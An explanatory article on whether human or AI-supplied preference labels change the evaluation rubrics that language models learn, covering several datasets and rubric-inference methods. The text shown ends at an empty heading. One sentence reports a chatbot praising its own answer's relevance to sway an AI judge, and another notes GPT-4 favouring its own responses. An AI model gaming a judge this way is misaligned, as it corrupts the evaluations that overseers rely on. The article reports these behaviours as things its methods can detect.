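# Does it matter whether humans or AI supplied the preference labels from which evaluation criteria are learned?

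## What are preference labels, and what would it mean for their source to change the criteria?

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. Some labels come from people, lay or expert, and some from another language model.

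A preference label records which response was chosen but not why. Researchers have recently tried to infer the reasons by having a language model, the rubric writer, read a set of labelled pairs and propose criteria that would explain the choices. A criterion is a single stated quality, such as factual accuracy, and a set of criteria is a rubric (some papers call it a constitution). Another model, the judge, can then apply the rubric to responses that nobody has labelled. If people and AI models choose for different reasons, a rubric learned from human labels may differ from one learned from AI labels. That difference would then affect any chatbot evaluation that uses the rubric, probably without the evaluator knowing.

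### One pair, two labellers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from the AI-labelled dataset of the same name. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model of the time, wrote two sentences recommending the morning or afternoon and suggesting that the user ask a healthcare professional about the dose. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote about twice as much. It recommended taking the supplements with a meal containing healthy fats, mentioned that mornings might be better for sleep, and also advised consulting a professional.

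GPT-4 was the labeller as well. For following the instruction it gave Falcon's answer 3 out of 5, complaining of a lack of detail, and gave its own answer 4. On that score the AI's choice is the longer answer. (A labeller marking its own work is an awkward arrangement, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, list a bias towards its own responses among GPT-4's weaknesses.)

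To compare the real scores with a hypothetical human label, suppose a person reads the same two answers and picks Falcon's because it names a time of day at once and then stops. A rubric writer might infer from the person's label that good answers are direct, and from GPT-4's label that good answers are detailed. But one pair of answers is not enough to confirm either inference. The same human label could also come from someone who distrusted the remark about sleep.

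### Why anyone collects labels

Preferences are useful where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which is better even though no test can mark one of them correct. Judging is also much easier than writing, so labellers can improve a model at tasks they could not do well themselves.

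*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two uses of the labels in training. Developers can train a reward model, a program that scores any response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Or they can tune the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A third use of the labels is to rank models. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two models and builds a league table from their votes.

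Human labels are expensive. Lambert says a typical contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away. Cui and colleagues say money, time and the labellers' knowledge limit human data, and they expect AI labels to improve as the models do. The early human datasets were also not very good. Wang and colleagues say they relied on crowd workers or volunteers with little quality control, and that GPT-4's labels were an improvement.

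The replacement is far from complete, though. Wang and colleagues objected in 2025 that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4, which picked the right response in only 86.0% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. They also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. The first objection is weaker now, because Claude 4 Sonnet reaches 94.6% on the same test without a rubric, as reported in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025). AI labelling also continues. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a newer pipeline in which a language model still scores responses on the aspects that Cui and colleagues chose in 2023.

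### A score without reasons

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a number r, and the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If GPT-4's vitamin D answer has r = 2 and Falcon's has r = 1, the formula predicts that labellers choose GPT-4's answer 73% of the time. If the two values of r are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

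The formula has no terms for accuracy, detail or brevity. The reward model outputs a single number, which may rise with any of these or with the amount of bold type. According to Lambert, that number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the labeller's culture and the layout of the screen. Any criteria the model has learned are spread across its billions of weights.

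Xie and colleagues replace the number r with a rubric, a list of sentences stating the criteria. The judge reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, then picks the better response. One criterion is to prefer concise wording and remove filler. Anyone can read that criterion, object to it or delete it. But it doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because the judge still has to decide what counts as filler.

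### How people labelled HelpSteer3-Preference

Xie and colleagues learned one rubric from the human labels in HelpSteer3-Preference and another from the AI labels in UltraFeedback. How each dataset was made affects how any such comparison should be interpreted.

HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2025, contains 40,476 pairs of responses, 18,638 of them on general topics. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them independently judged each pair. The scale ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no ties allowed. They justified each judgment in a sentence or two and could use a search engine but no AI tools.

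A program then merged the judgements. Suppose five people compare the vitamin D answers, with negative numbers favouring Falcon's, and give scores of −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3. The program keeps the three closest scores (−2, −1, −1), averages them and rounds to −1, which means Falcon's answer is slightly better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the other answer. If even the closest three scores were more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues dropped the pair.

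The labellers had guidelines that ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, then length, then complexity of language. They were to consider length and complexity only when everything else was equal, and to lean slightly towards the shorter answer when two seemed tied. So the imagined person who chose Falcon's answer for its brevity might have been expressing a preference or following an instruction.

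### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects fixed in advance: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty. The researchers gave GPT-4 a document for each aspect describing what each score meant. They also gave it all four answers at once so that it would apply the same standard to each, and required a written rationale for every score.

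The result is a set of scores, but most training methods need pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, gave the rule for a widely used "binarized" version. The answer with the highest mean score becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. They picked at random instead of taking the worst answer because this gave more variety and made the training task harder. If GPT-4's vitamin D answer had the highest mean of the four, Falcon's had a one-in-three chance of being the rejected response. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

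The reduction discards a lot of information, including the size of the gap between the means. A mean of 4.5 against 4.25 yields the same label as 5 against 1. The dataset's creators, not GPT-4, chose to give the four aspects equal weight in the mean.

GPT-4 was therefore applying criteria it had been given. If a rubric writer studies UltraFeedback and reports that good answers are truthful and follow instructions, it may have identified GPT-4's own preferences, or only recovered the criteria that Cui and colleagues wrote. The answers also partly reflect those criteria, because before each one the answering model received a principle related to the aspects, such as an instruction to be honest. The human labellers had guidelines too, so comparing the two datasets partly means comparing two sets of guidelines. These overlap, since under both, good answers are helpful and accurate and do what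 the user asked.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two labellers is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they choose the same response. It looks better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, give the definition as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

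where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Take 100 pairs on which a person and an AI model agree 80 times, and let each of them pick the first-placed response half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Zero would mean no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how evenly the labellers choose between the first and second response. If both picked the first-placed response 90 times in 100, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa of about −0.11. Shuffling the responses prevents this. Findeis and colleagues note that chance agreement is 50% by design when one labeller has no access to the order, however biased the other may be.

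Allowing ties also changes the baseline for chance agreement. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random choices would match about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a student in 59.7% of cases on average, while the students agreed with one another in 54.7% to 58.1%. With chance at one third, kappa is roughly 0.40 between GPT-4 and a student and 0.34 between students. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a given student about as often as another student did.

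However, kappa only measures how often raters make the same choice, and they can do so for different reasons. A person and GPT-4 could both pick the longer vitamin D answer, the person because it includes a tip about meals and GPT-4 because it has more detail.

### Three senses in which criteria can change

"The criteria changed" can mean that their wording changed. One rubric might contain "gives relevant detail" and another "covers the factors that affect the answer", yet both may lead to the same winner in every pair of responses. A difference in wording is therefore weak evidence that the rubrics lead to different judgments.

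A change in criteria can also be a change in their weights, or how strongly each one counts in the overall choice. Suppose two rubrics both contain detail and brevity, and GPT-4's vitamin D answer wins on detail by the same margin as Falcon's wins on brevity. GPT-4's longer answer wins overall if detail is weighted 0.7 and brevity 0.3, but Falcon's shorter one wins if the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Comparing only the names of the criteria would miss this change. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) isolates this kind of change in scientific peer review. It examines how human reviewers and two language models, reviewing the same conference papers, combine scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall score.

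Finally, the verdicts can change, so that a judge using one rubric picks different winners from a judge using another. This sense matters most in practice because developers train on the verdicts or publish them. *Helpful or Safe?*, a conference abstract, gives an idea of how much verdicts can change on fixed pairs by re-scoring 500 pairs from binarized UltraFeedback with existing reward models. Two general-purpose models reproduced the original choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained to detect safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The abstract takes this as a sign that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That may be right, but Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations in UltraFeedback, and a safety scorer has little to measure in answers to a question about vitamin D.

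### Five things that can vary

Two studies may arrive at different rubrics because they used different prompts, responses, labellers, rubric writers or judges. Source dependence here means a change in the learned criteria that comes from changing only the labeller.

The comparison by Xie and colleagues holds two of the five fixed:

| | Human source | AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General part of HelpSteer3-Preference, from real chatbot conversations | UltraFeedback, from six instruction datasets |
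| Responses | 17 models current in August 2024 | 17 different models from 2023 or earlier |
| Labeller | Three to five people per pair | GPT-4 |
| Rubric writer | Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba | Qwen3-32B |
| Judge | Several Qwen3 models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet | The same models |

The difference in prompts can itself change the criteria. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required labellers to skip requests for medical advice, so they might well have skipped the vitamin D question. A rubric writer can only find criteria that are relevant to the pairs it is given. If one dataset has more medical questions and the other more fiction, the rubrics could differ even if the same person labelled both. A difference in prompts can also hide a real difference between labellers.

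Results about trained models have the same weakness. Ivison and colleagues tuned the same model separately on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores over a range of tests. The model scored highest with UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, at 61.0, against 58.1 with the best human-labelled dataset and 56.8 before preference training. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better labeller, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size. The closest comparison is between two versions of AlpacaFarm, one labelled by humans and the other by GPT-4. The model scored 56.2 with the human-labelled version and 56.9 with the GPT-4 version, which had twice as many preference pairs.

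A proper test would have people and an AI model separately label the same questions and answer pairs, including the vitamin D example and thousands of others. The same rubric writer would then write a rubric from each set of labels, and the same judge would apply both rubrics. The people and the model would also need the same instructions. Otherwise, a preference for short answers in the human labels could come from a line in the guidelines but be wrongly attributed to the labellers being human.

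## How is a rubric inferred from preference pairs?

Any test of whether the label source matters depends on how the rubric writer turns labelled pairs into criteria. If the writer mostly records generic ideas about good answers from its own training, human and AI labels will produce the same rubric even when the labellers wanted different things. The two main methods for this step use the labels at different points and differ in how much the writer can rely on its own ideas.

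### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards, from judgements to principles. They look for the rubric c that solves this problem:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

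Here p_o stands for the original labels, and p_M(c) for the labels that a model M gives to the same pairs when it follows c. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. A rubric can have at most n principles, usually five. Without this limit, it could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce the labels without explaining them.

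Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm approximates the best rubric in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the chosen response marked, and suggests short rules that might explain the choice. It does this under two prompts. One of them tells the model that the labeller was looking for bad responses, because a single prompt rarely drew out both favourable and unfavourable rules.
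2. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups rules whose numbers are close.
3. The program picks one rule from each group at random and discards the rest as duplicates.
4. The language model reads the pairs again, without the labels. For each rule it states which response the rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
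5. The program compares these votes with the labels. It drops rules that don't help and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

Suppose the vitamin D answers are one of 100 pairs, and the label favours GPT-4's longer answer. The model might propose one rule preferring more detail and another preferring advice to take supplements with food. If the detail rule applies to 80 pairs and matches the label in 50 of them, it scores 50 − 30 = 20, and the program probably keeps it. If the food rule applies to only two pairs, the program discards it, even if it matches the label in both.

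The labels affect this procedure in step 1, where the model sees which response won, and again in step 5, where the program counts matches. The writer's own ideas come in at step 1, since a reason that the model doesn't think of can never reach the rubric. They also affect step 4, where the model decides what a rule such as "more polite" means for two particular answers. After step 1 the algorithm only discards rules and never rewrites them, which Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, consider a bottleneck. (One rule in their own runs was about a user's interest in a particular hot sauce.)

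### Invented preferences and reversed ones

To check that the algorithm can find rules, Findeis and colleagues built three datasets, each with 30 pairs and three known rules. The first used arbitrary rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry). In the second, the preferred answer was the truthful, helpful or polite one. The third used the same pairs as the second with every label reversed.

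They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. They took the majority choice as the label, learned a rubric from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They repeated the experiment with the labels reversed, so that the response most people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o wrote all the AlpacaEval rubrics, and both GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over six runs.

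| Labels | Judge | No rubric | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Invented, ordinary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| Invented, ordinary tastes reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval as given | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval as given | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
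| AlpacaEval reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

The two AlpacaEval experiments with GPT-4o come close to a controlled test of whether the source of the labels matters, because only the labels change. With the original labels, GPT-4o used the learned rubric to pick the response people had chosen in 68.5% of test pairs. With the reversed labels, it picked the response people had rejected in 66.4%. The rubric therefore follows its labels, even when they contradict what the rubric's writer would have chosen. A larger run, with 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, gave a similar but weaker result, 61.5% with the rubric against 33.8% without.

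However, reversing every label is about the largest change anyone can make, and it's easy to describe. GPT-4o's choices without a rubric, when reversed, match 72.3% of the reversed labels, so an instruction to pick the worse response might well have done better than the five learned principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona" that goes against its usual preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover. The test shows that a rubric can capture the direction of the labels, but human and AI labellers agree on most pairs, so telling them apart would require capturing much finer differences.

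With the original labels, GPT-4o already agreed with the AlpacaEval labellers fairly well, and giving it the rubric lowered its accuracy by four points. When a judge could have made most of the same choices without reading the rubric, reconstruction accuracy is very weak evidence of whether the rubric captured the labellers' reasons. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It affects most comparisons of human and AI labels, since current models already largely agree with both.

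The choice of judge model also affects the results. GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the same rubrics as GPT-4o, inferred from reversed labels, but still mostly chose the responses people had originally preferred. Someone who compared rubrics only by GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices could have concluded that reversing the labels had barely changed the criteria.

### Which use of the labels matters

The algorithm uses the labels both to propose rules and to test them. Findeis and colleagues separated these uses with an ablation (an experiment that removes part of a method). They kept the proposal step but replaced testing and filtering with a random choice among the clustered rules. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 31.1% on the reversed synthetic labels and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the judge had largely gone back to its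 usual preferences. The rubric matched the reversed labels only when the algorithm also discarded rules that failed to predict them.

Changing how the writer made its proposals had less consistent effects. Replacing the usual two prompts with a single neutral one lowered accuracy on the reversed synthetic labels to 62.8% but barely changed it on reversed AlpacaEval. Showing the writer five pairs at once raised accuracy on reversed AlpacaEval to 72.1% but lowered it on the reversed synthetic labels to 69.4%.

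The method has also detected differences smaller than a full reversal. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups from different regions in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries. One group liked the model Mistral-7b more than usual, and the other disliked Llama-2-7b more than usual. The first group's rubrics asked for concise answers, and the second's often asked for more detailed descriptions. Each group's rubric reproduced that group's labels better than the other group's rubric did (77.2% against 50.0% for the first group's labels, and 61.5% against 37.9% for the second's). This is suggestive, but the groups judged different pairs, only 30 and 80 of them, and the researchers tested each rubric on the pairs it came from. The contrast could also partly come from how Mistral-7b and Llama-2-7b write.

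A rule can predict labels well without being the labeller's reason for choosing. In a check on about 13,000 human-labelled pairs, a rule preferring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the labels it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Few people would say they wanted an answer that was too long. They may have wanted completeness, which is more common in long answers, and a rule about completeness might have predicted the same choices. Findeis and colleagues say that very different rubrics can fit a dataset equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show what the labeller was thinking.

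### Auto-Rubric

Xie and colleagues first published their method as *Auto-Rubric* (2025). It also checks criteria against the labels, but one pair at a time. Qwen3-32B reads a prompt, its two responses and the label, and proposes criteria for that pair. The same model then judges the responses by those criteria, without seeing the label. If it picks the response labelled as better, the criteria go into a common pool. If it doesn't, the model revises the failed criteria using the label, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

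In the vitamin D example, suppose the label favours Falcon's short answer. The model first proposes the criterion that a good answer should be helpful, but the judge picks GPT-4's answer. The model then revises the criterion to require that an answer name a time of day immediately and then stop. The judge now picks Falcon's answer, matching the label, so the criterion goes into the pool.

The pool soon fills up with different wordings of the same few ideas. To choose a varied core set, Xie and colleagues use a measure called the coding rate:

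C(R) = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² |R|) )

R is a set of criteria, and |R| is the number of criteria in it. E is a table with one column per criterion, containing the numbers an embedding model assigns to its meaning. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and det is the determinant, which is larger when the columns point in more varied directions. The constant ε sets how much fine detail counts. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the criterion that raises C the most.

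Take ε = 0.5, natural logarithms and columns of length 1. Suppose the set contains one criterion, "check the facts". Then C = ½ ln(1 + 1/0.25) = ½ ln 5, or about 0.805. For two criteria, the formula reduces to ½ ln(9 − 4s²), where s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for identical ones. There are two candidates for second place:

- "Avoid factual errors" is nearly a duplicate, with s = 0.95. It would raise C to 0.842, a gain of 0.038.
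- "Use the format the user asked for" is quite distinct, with s = 0.2. It would raise C to 1.090, a gain of 0.285.

The program adds the criterion about format, which gains more than seven times as much. An exact copy of the first criterion would gain nothing.

The formula has no term for the labels. Each criterion in the pool has helped to recover the label of the pair it came from, but this stage doesn't check it against any other pair. Inverse Constitutional AI, by contrast, requires a rule to predict labels across the whole dataset. The coding rate also doesn't measure how often an idea comes up. If directness explains 60 labels out of 70 and humour explains one, each can enter the core set once, and humour may enter sooner if it is less like the criteria already there. So if people and an AI model used the same criteria but weighted them differently, this step would remove most of the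 evidence of that difference.

Finally, a language model groups the core set under at most five headings, with more specific advice below each, without seeing the labels at this stage. The prompt requires headings that apply to every query and don't contradict one another, so the number and generality of the headings are partly design choices. From the human labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, the method produced headings on factual accuracy, adherence to the prompt, clarity and organisation, comprehensive detail, and consistency of narrative and context.

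Answers should be concise under the clarity heading and comprehensive under the next one. The rubric has no weights to show which matters more, so the judge has to decide, and a model's own preferences again influence the judgment.

### What each stage adds

Xie and colleagues removed the stages one at a time and measured how often Qwen3-32B picked the better response on two standard tests when it used the resulting rubric.

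| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| One attempt per pair, no revision | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Revision without seeing the failed criteria | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Random choice from the pool | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Flat list with no headings | 81.14% | 87.41% |
| Headings without specific advice | 80.77% | 87.59% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

The full method gains 6.7 points on RewardBench 2, of which 4.3 come from writing criteria in a single attempt and 2.4 from checking and revising them. On RM-Bench, the single attempt adds 0.4 points and revision adds another 2.0. Choosing a diverse set of criteria instead of a random one adds 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench. The headings with their advice add about one point or less compared with a flat list.

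Those gains are useful for anyone who wants a better judge, but they don't show how much of the rubric came from the labels. Qwen3-32B could probably write sensible criteria about accuracy and clarity without seeing any labels, and such criteria might also improve its scores. A run with scrambled or reversed labels would help separate the labels' contribution from the model's own, but none of the versions in the table uses them.

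A further check removed the headings one at a time. Removing clarity lowered accuracy the most, by 7.1 points, while removing any of the others lowered it by 3.7 to 4.8 points. But used alone, no heading matched more than 68.2% of the labels in the pairs where it favoured one response.

The method also needs little data. It took pairs in batches of ten and stopped when the gain in coding rate stayed below 0.002 for two batches in a row. On HelpSteer3-Preference, it stopped after seven batches, having used 70 of the 4,626 available pairs (1.5%). Xie and colleagues conclude that a very small fraction of the data captures the core criteria behind people's preferences.

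The stopping rule measures whether new criteria add new meanings, not whether the rubric predicts more labels, so it doesn't show that 70 pairs are enough. The gains also shrink partly because the formula divides by |R|, the number of criteria. With ε = 0.5, adding a second criterion gains 0.29 even if it is unrelated to the first, a third unrelated one gains 0.17 and a fourth 0.12. After about forty criteria, one more would gain less than 0.002 even if no two had anything in common. The rubric's good results on outside tests are better evidence that 70 pairs were enough for a useful judge, but they don't show that 70 pairs are enough to detect a difference between two groups of labellers.

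### A plausible reason for any label

The revision loop recovers most of the labels. Using the criteria, the judge chose the preferred response in 86.1% of HelpSteer3-Preference pairs in the first round and 95.8% by the tenth. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback figures are higher because GPT-4's labels follow more consistent patterns than people's do. The UltraFeedback pairs may also be easier, since the binarized version picks its rejected answers at random.

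The final recovery rates are weak evidence that the criteria are the labellers' own, because the rubric writer knows the label in every round and can keep trying until its rubric reproduces it. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would recover 99.9% of labels, even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation is only illustrative.

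If the label in the vitamin D pair favours Falcon's answer and a criterion rewarding its directness fails, the writer can propose one that penalises GPT-4's remark about sleep, or one that favours two-sentence answers. The loop keeps whichever criterion the judge accepts. Even if a person picked Falcon's answer by accident, the pool would still receive a sensible criterion.

The obvious safeguard is to test criteria on pairs that their writer hasn't seen. A reason made up to explain one label will usually fail to predict others, unless it happens to correlate with something the labellers actually preferred.

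### Later methods

More recent work changes when the criteria are written, which pairs they come from, or who writes them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria while a chatbot is being trained. It starts with a rubric for each prompt, written by people in the datasets used. At each training step, another model compares answers from the current chatbot with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new weighted criteria. These can catch bad habits that the original rubric doesn't cover, such as the chatbot praising the relevance of its own answer to sway the judge. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

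Nobody labels the pairs in OnlineRubrics. The prompt instructs the model that extracts criteria to base each one on something in the responses, but the model decides which differences are good. Human influence comes from the starting rubric, and the new criteria could almost entirely reflect the extracting model's preferences.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, concentrate on difficult pairs. They build a bank of criteria from HelpSteer3, train a small program to choose the relevant ones for each prompt, and learn a weight for each criterion. A weighted sum of the judge's verdicts then decides between two responses. After each round of training, the method finds the pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly right and writes new criteria for them. It also has a language model write new answers that are plausible but worse than the preferred one. The labels for these extra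 pairs come from the instruction to the model, not from anyone's judgement, so a rubric based on human labels is also based partly on machine-made ones.

On RubricBench, a benchmark of hard pairs, the full method reached 82.8% accuracy with its learned weights, but only 64.3% when every chosen criterion counted equally. Criteria that people wrote for each prompt reached 83.1% with the same judge. Despite this similar accuracy, on 26.8% of the 1,147 pairs either the learned or the human criteria gave the right verdict, but not both. In one such pair, a user wanted a personal statement polished. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised statement itself.

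Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write a weighted rubric from the research question alone. The rubrics score the long reports that AI research agents produce from web searches. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair and the majority deciding the label. During training, the model received a reward of +1 if its rubric gave the experts' preferred report a higher score and −1 if not. It received a further reward when another language model judged the rubric coherent and relevant, and a penalty for breaking the required format.

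This design allows a rough estimate of what the human labels contribute. Without training, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote rubrics that picked the experts' choice in 58.54% of the test pairs. Training on the other model's assessments of the rubrics raised this to 61.50%, training on the human preferences to 64.81%, and training on both to 65.68%. So the human labels improved accuracy, but much of that accuracy was already present before training. A fixed set of general, human-written criteria did no better than chance, at 48.78%.

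Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. The generator is within six points of that limit. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because the test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are easier to predict than a single expert's choice. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the generator rather than from disagreement among the experts.

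## How much do criteria vary from one preference dataset to another?

Xie and colleagues compared one human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, with one AI-labelled dataset, UltraFeedback. A difference between the rubrics learned from them is hard to interpret without knowing how much rubrics from two human-labelled datasets would differ. If groups of people disagree sharply with each other, a similar gap between people and GPT-4 needs no special explanation.

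Two recent studies help show how much criteria vary between preference datasets. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes what labellers prefer in seven datasets, and *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits rubrics learned from four.

### Finding features without a list of criteria

Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric both start by asking a language model why a labeller chose one response over the other. Movva and colleagues instead start without the labels, using an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers and subtracting one response's numbers from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it.

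To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that recodes a long list of numbers as a shorter list, mostly zeros, and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Because the network can use only a few non-zero entries per pair, each entry tends to represent one recurring difference, or feature. The short list here has 32 entries, about four of them non-zero for a typical pair. The sign of an entry shows which response has more of the feature. For the two vitamin D answers, one entry might represent detail and another advice about meals, with GPT-4's answer having more of both.

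GPT-5 then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a phrase describing the difference. A smaller model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the model's answers don't correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values. About 20 of the 32 features remain in an average dataset.

The labels come in only at the last step, a regression for each feature:

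P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, with γ controlling for length. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more likely a response is to win, on average, when it has more of the feature than the other response instead of less. A change of +10 points could mean winning 55% of the time instead of 45%. This is a correlation, and they caution that the feature may not have caused the choice.

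A comparison with a reward model trained on the same labels shows how much the features miss. It uses AUC, a measure of prediction on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Over the five datasets analysed most closely, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. Their share of the reward model's improvement was 93% for votes from the website Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of crowd workers' choices. The HH-RLHF features therefore miss most of what predicts that dataset's labels.

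In one dataset, some labellers explained their choices in writing, and their explanations give the method some support. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four strongest features, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### What a dataset can measure

Labels can only show a preference about a feature if the two responses differ in it. If both responses to every prompt are polite, the labels contain no evidence about politeness, however much the labellers value it. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences" and the features that predict the labels "expressed preferences".

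Two of their datasets show how much the criteria depend on the responses being compared. People in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, while Community Alignment's came from one model, which was instructed to write four answers to each prompt that expressed diverse values. PRISM's features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion, while Community Alignment's concern content, such as whether an answer mentions sustainability or recommends something luxurious.

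A rubric writer would find plenty of evidence about evasiveness and little about luxury in PRISM, and the reverse in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in this way even before anyone labels the response pairs.

### Who labelled the seven datasets?

| Dataset | Responses from | Labels from |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the Arena website) | Many competing chatbots | Visitors' votes |
| Community Alignment | One model, prompted for diverse values | The people who wrote the prompts |
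| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's early models | Crowd workers |
| PRISM | 21 models | The people who wrote the prompts |
| Reddit | Other Reddit users | Upvotes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three small Alpaca models | People, after a joint human and AI safety check |
| Tulu 3 | A pool of open and proprietary models | GPT-4o |

So one of the seven has AI labels, despite the "human feedback" in the study's title. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on the same four aspects that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o cost about $10,000 for a set built from 271,000 prompts, a small fraction of what Lambert says a typical contract for human labels costs.

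*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a mixed case. People and an AI system jointly assessed whether each answer was safe before annotators chose between answers. Language models also wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, many of them designed to elicit harm.

Movva and colleagues focus on the other five datasets, so their main contrasts are between groups of people. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The remaining prompts depend more on taste, and a comparison that included the removed questions might well find more agreement.

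### Opposite preferences

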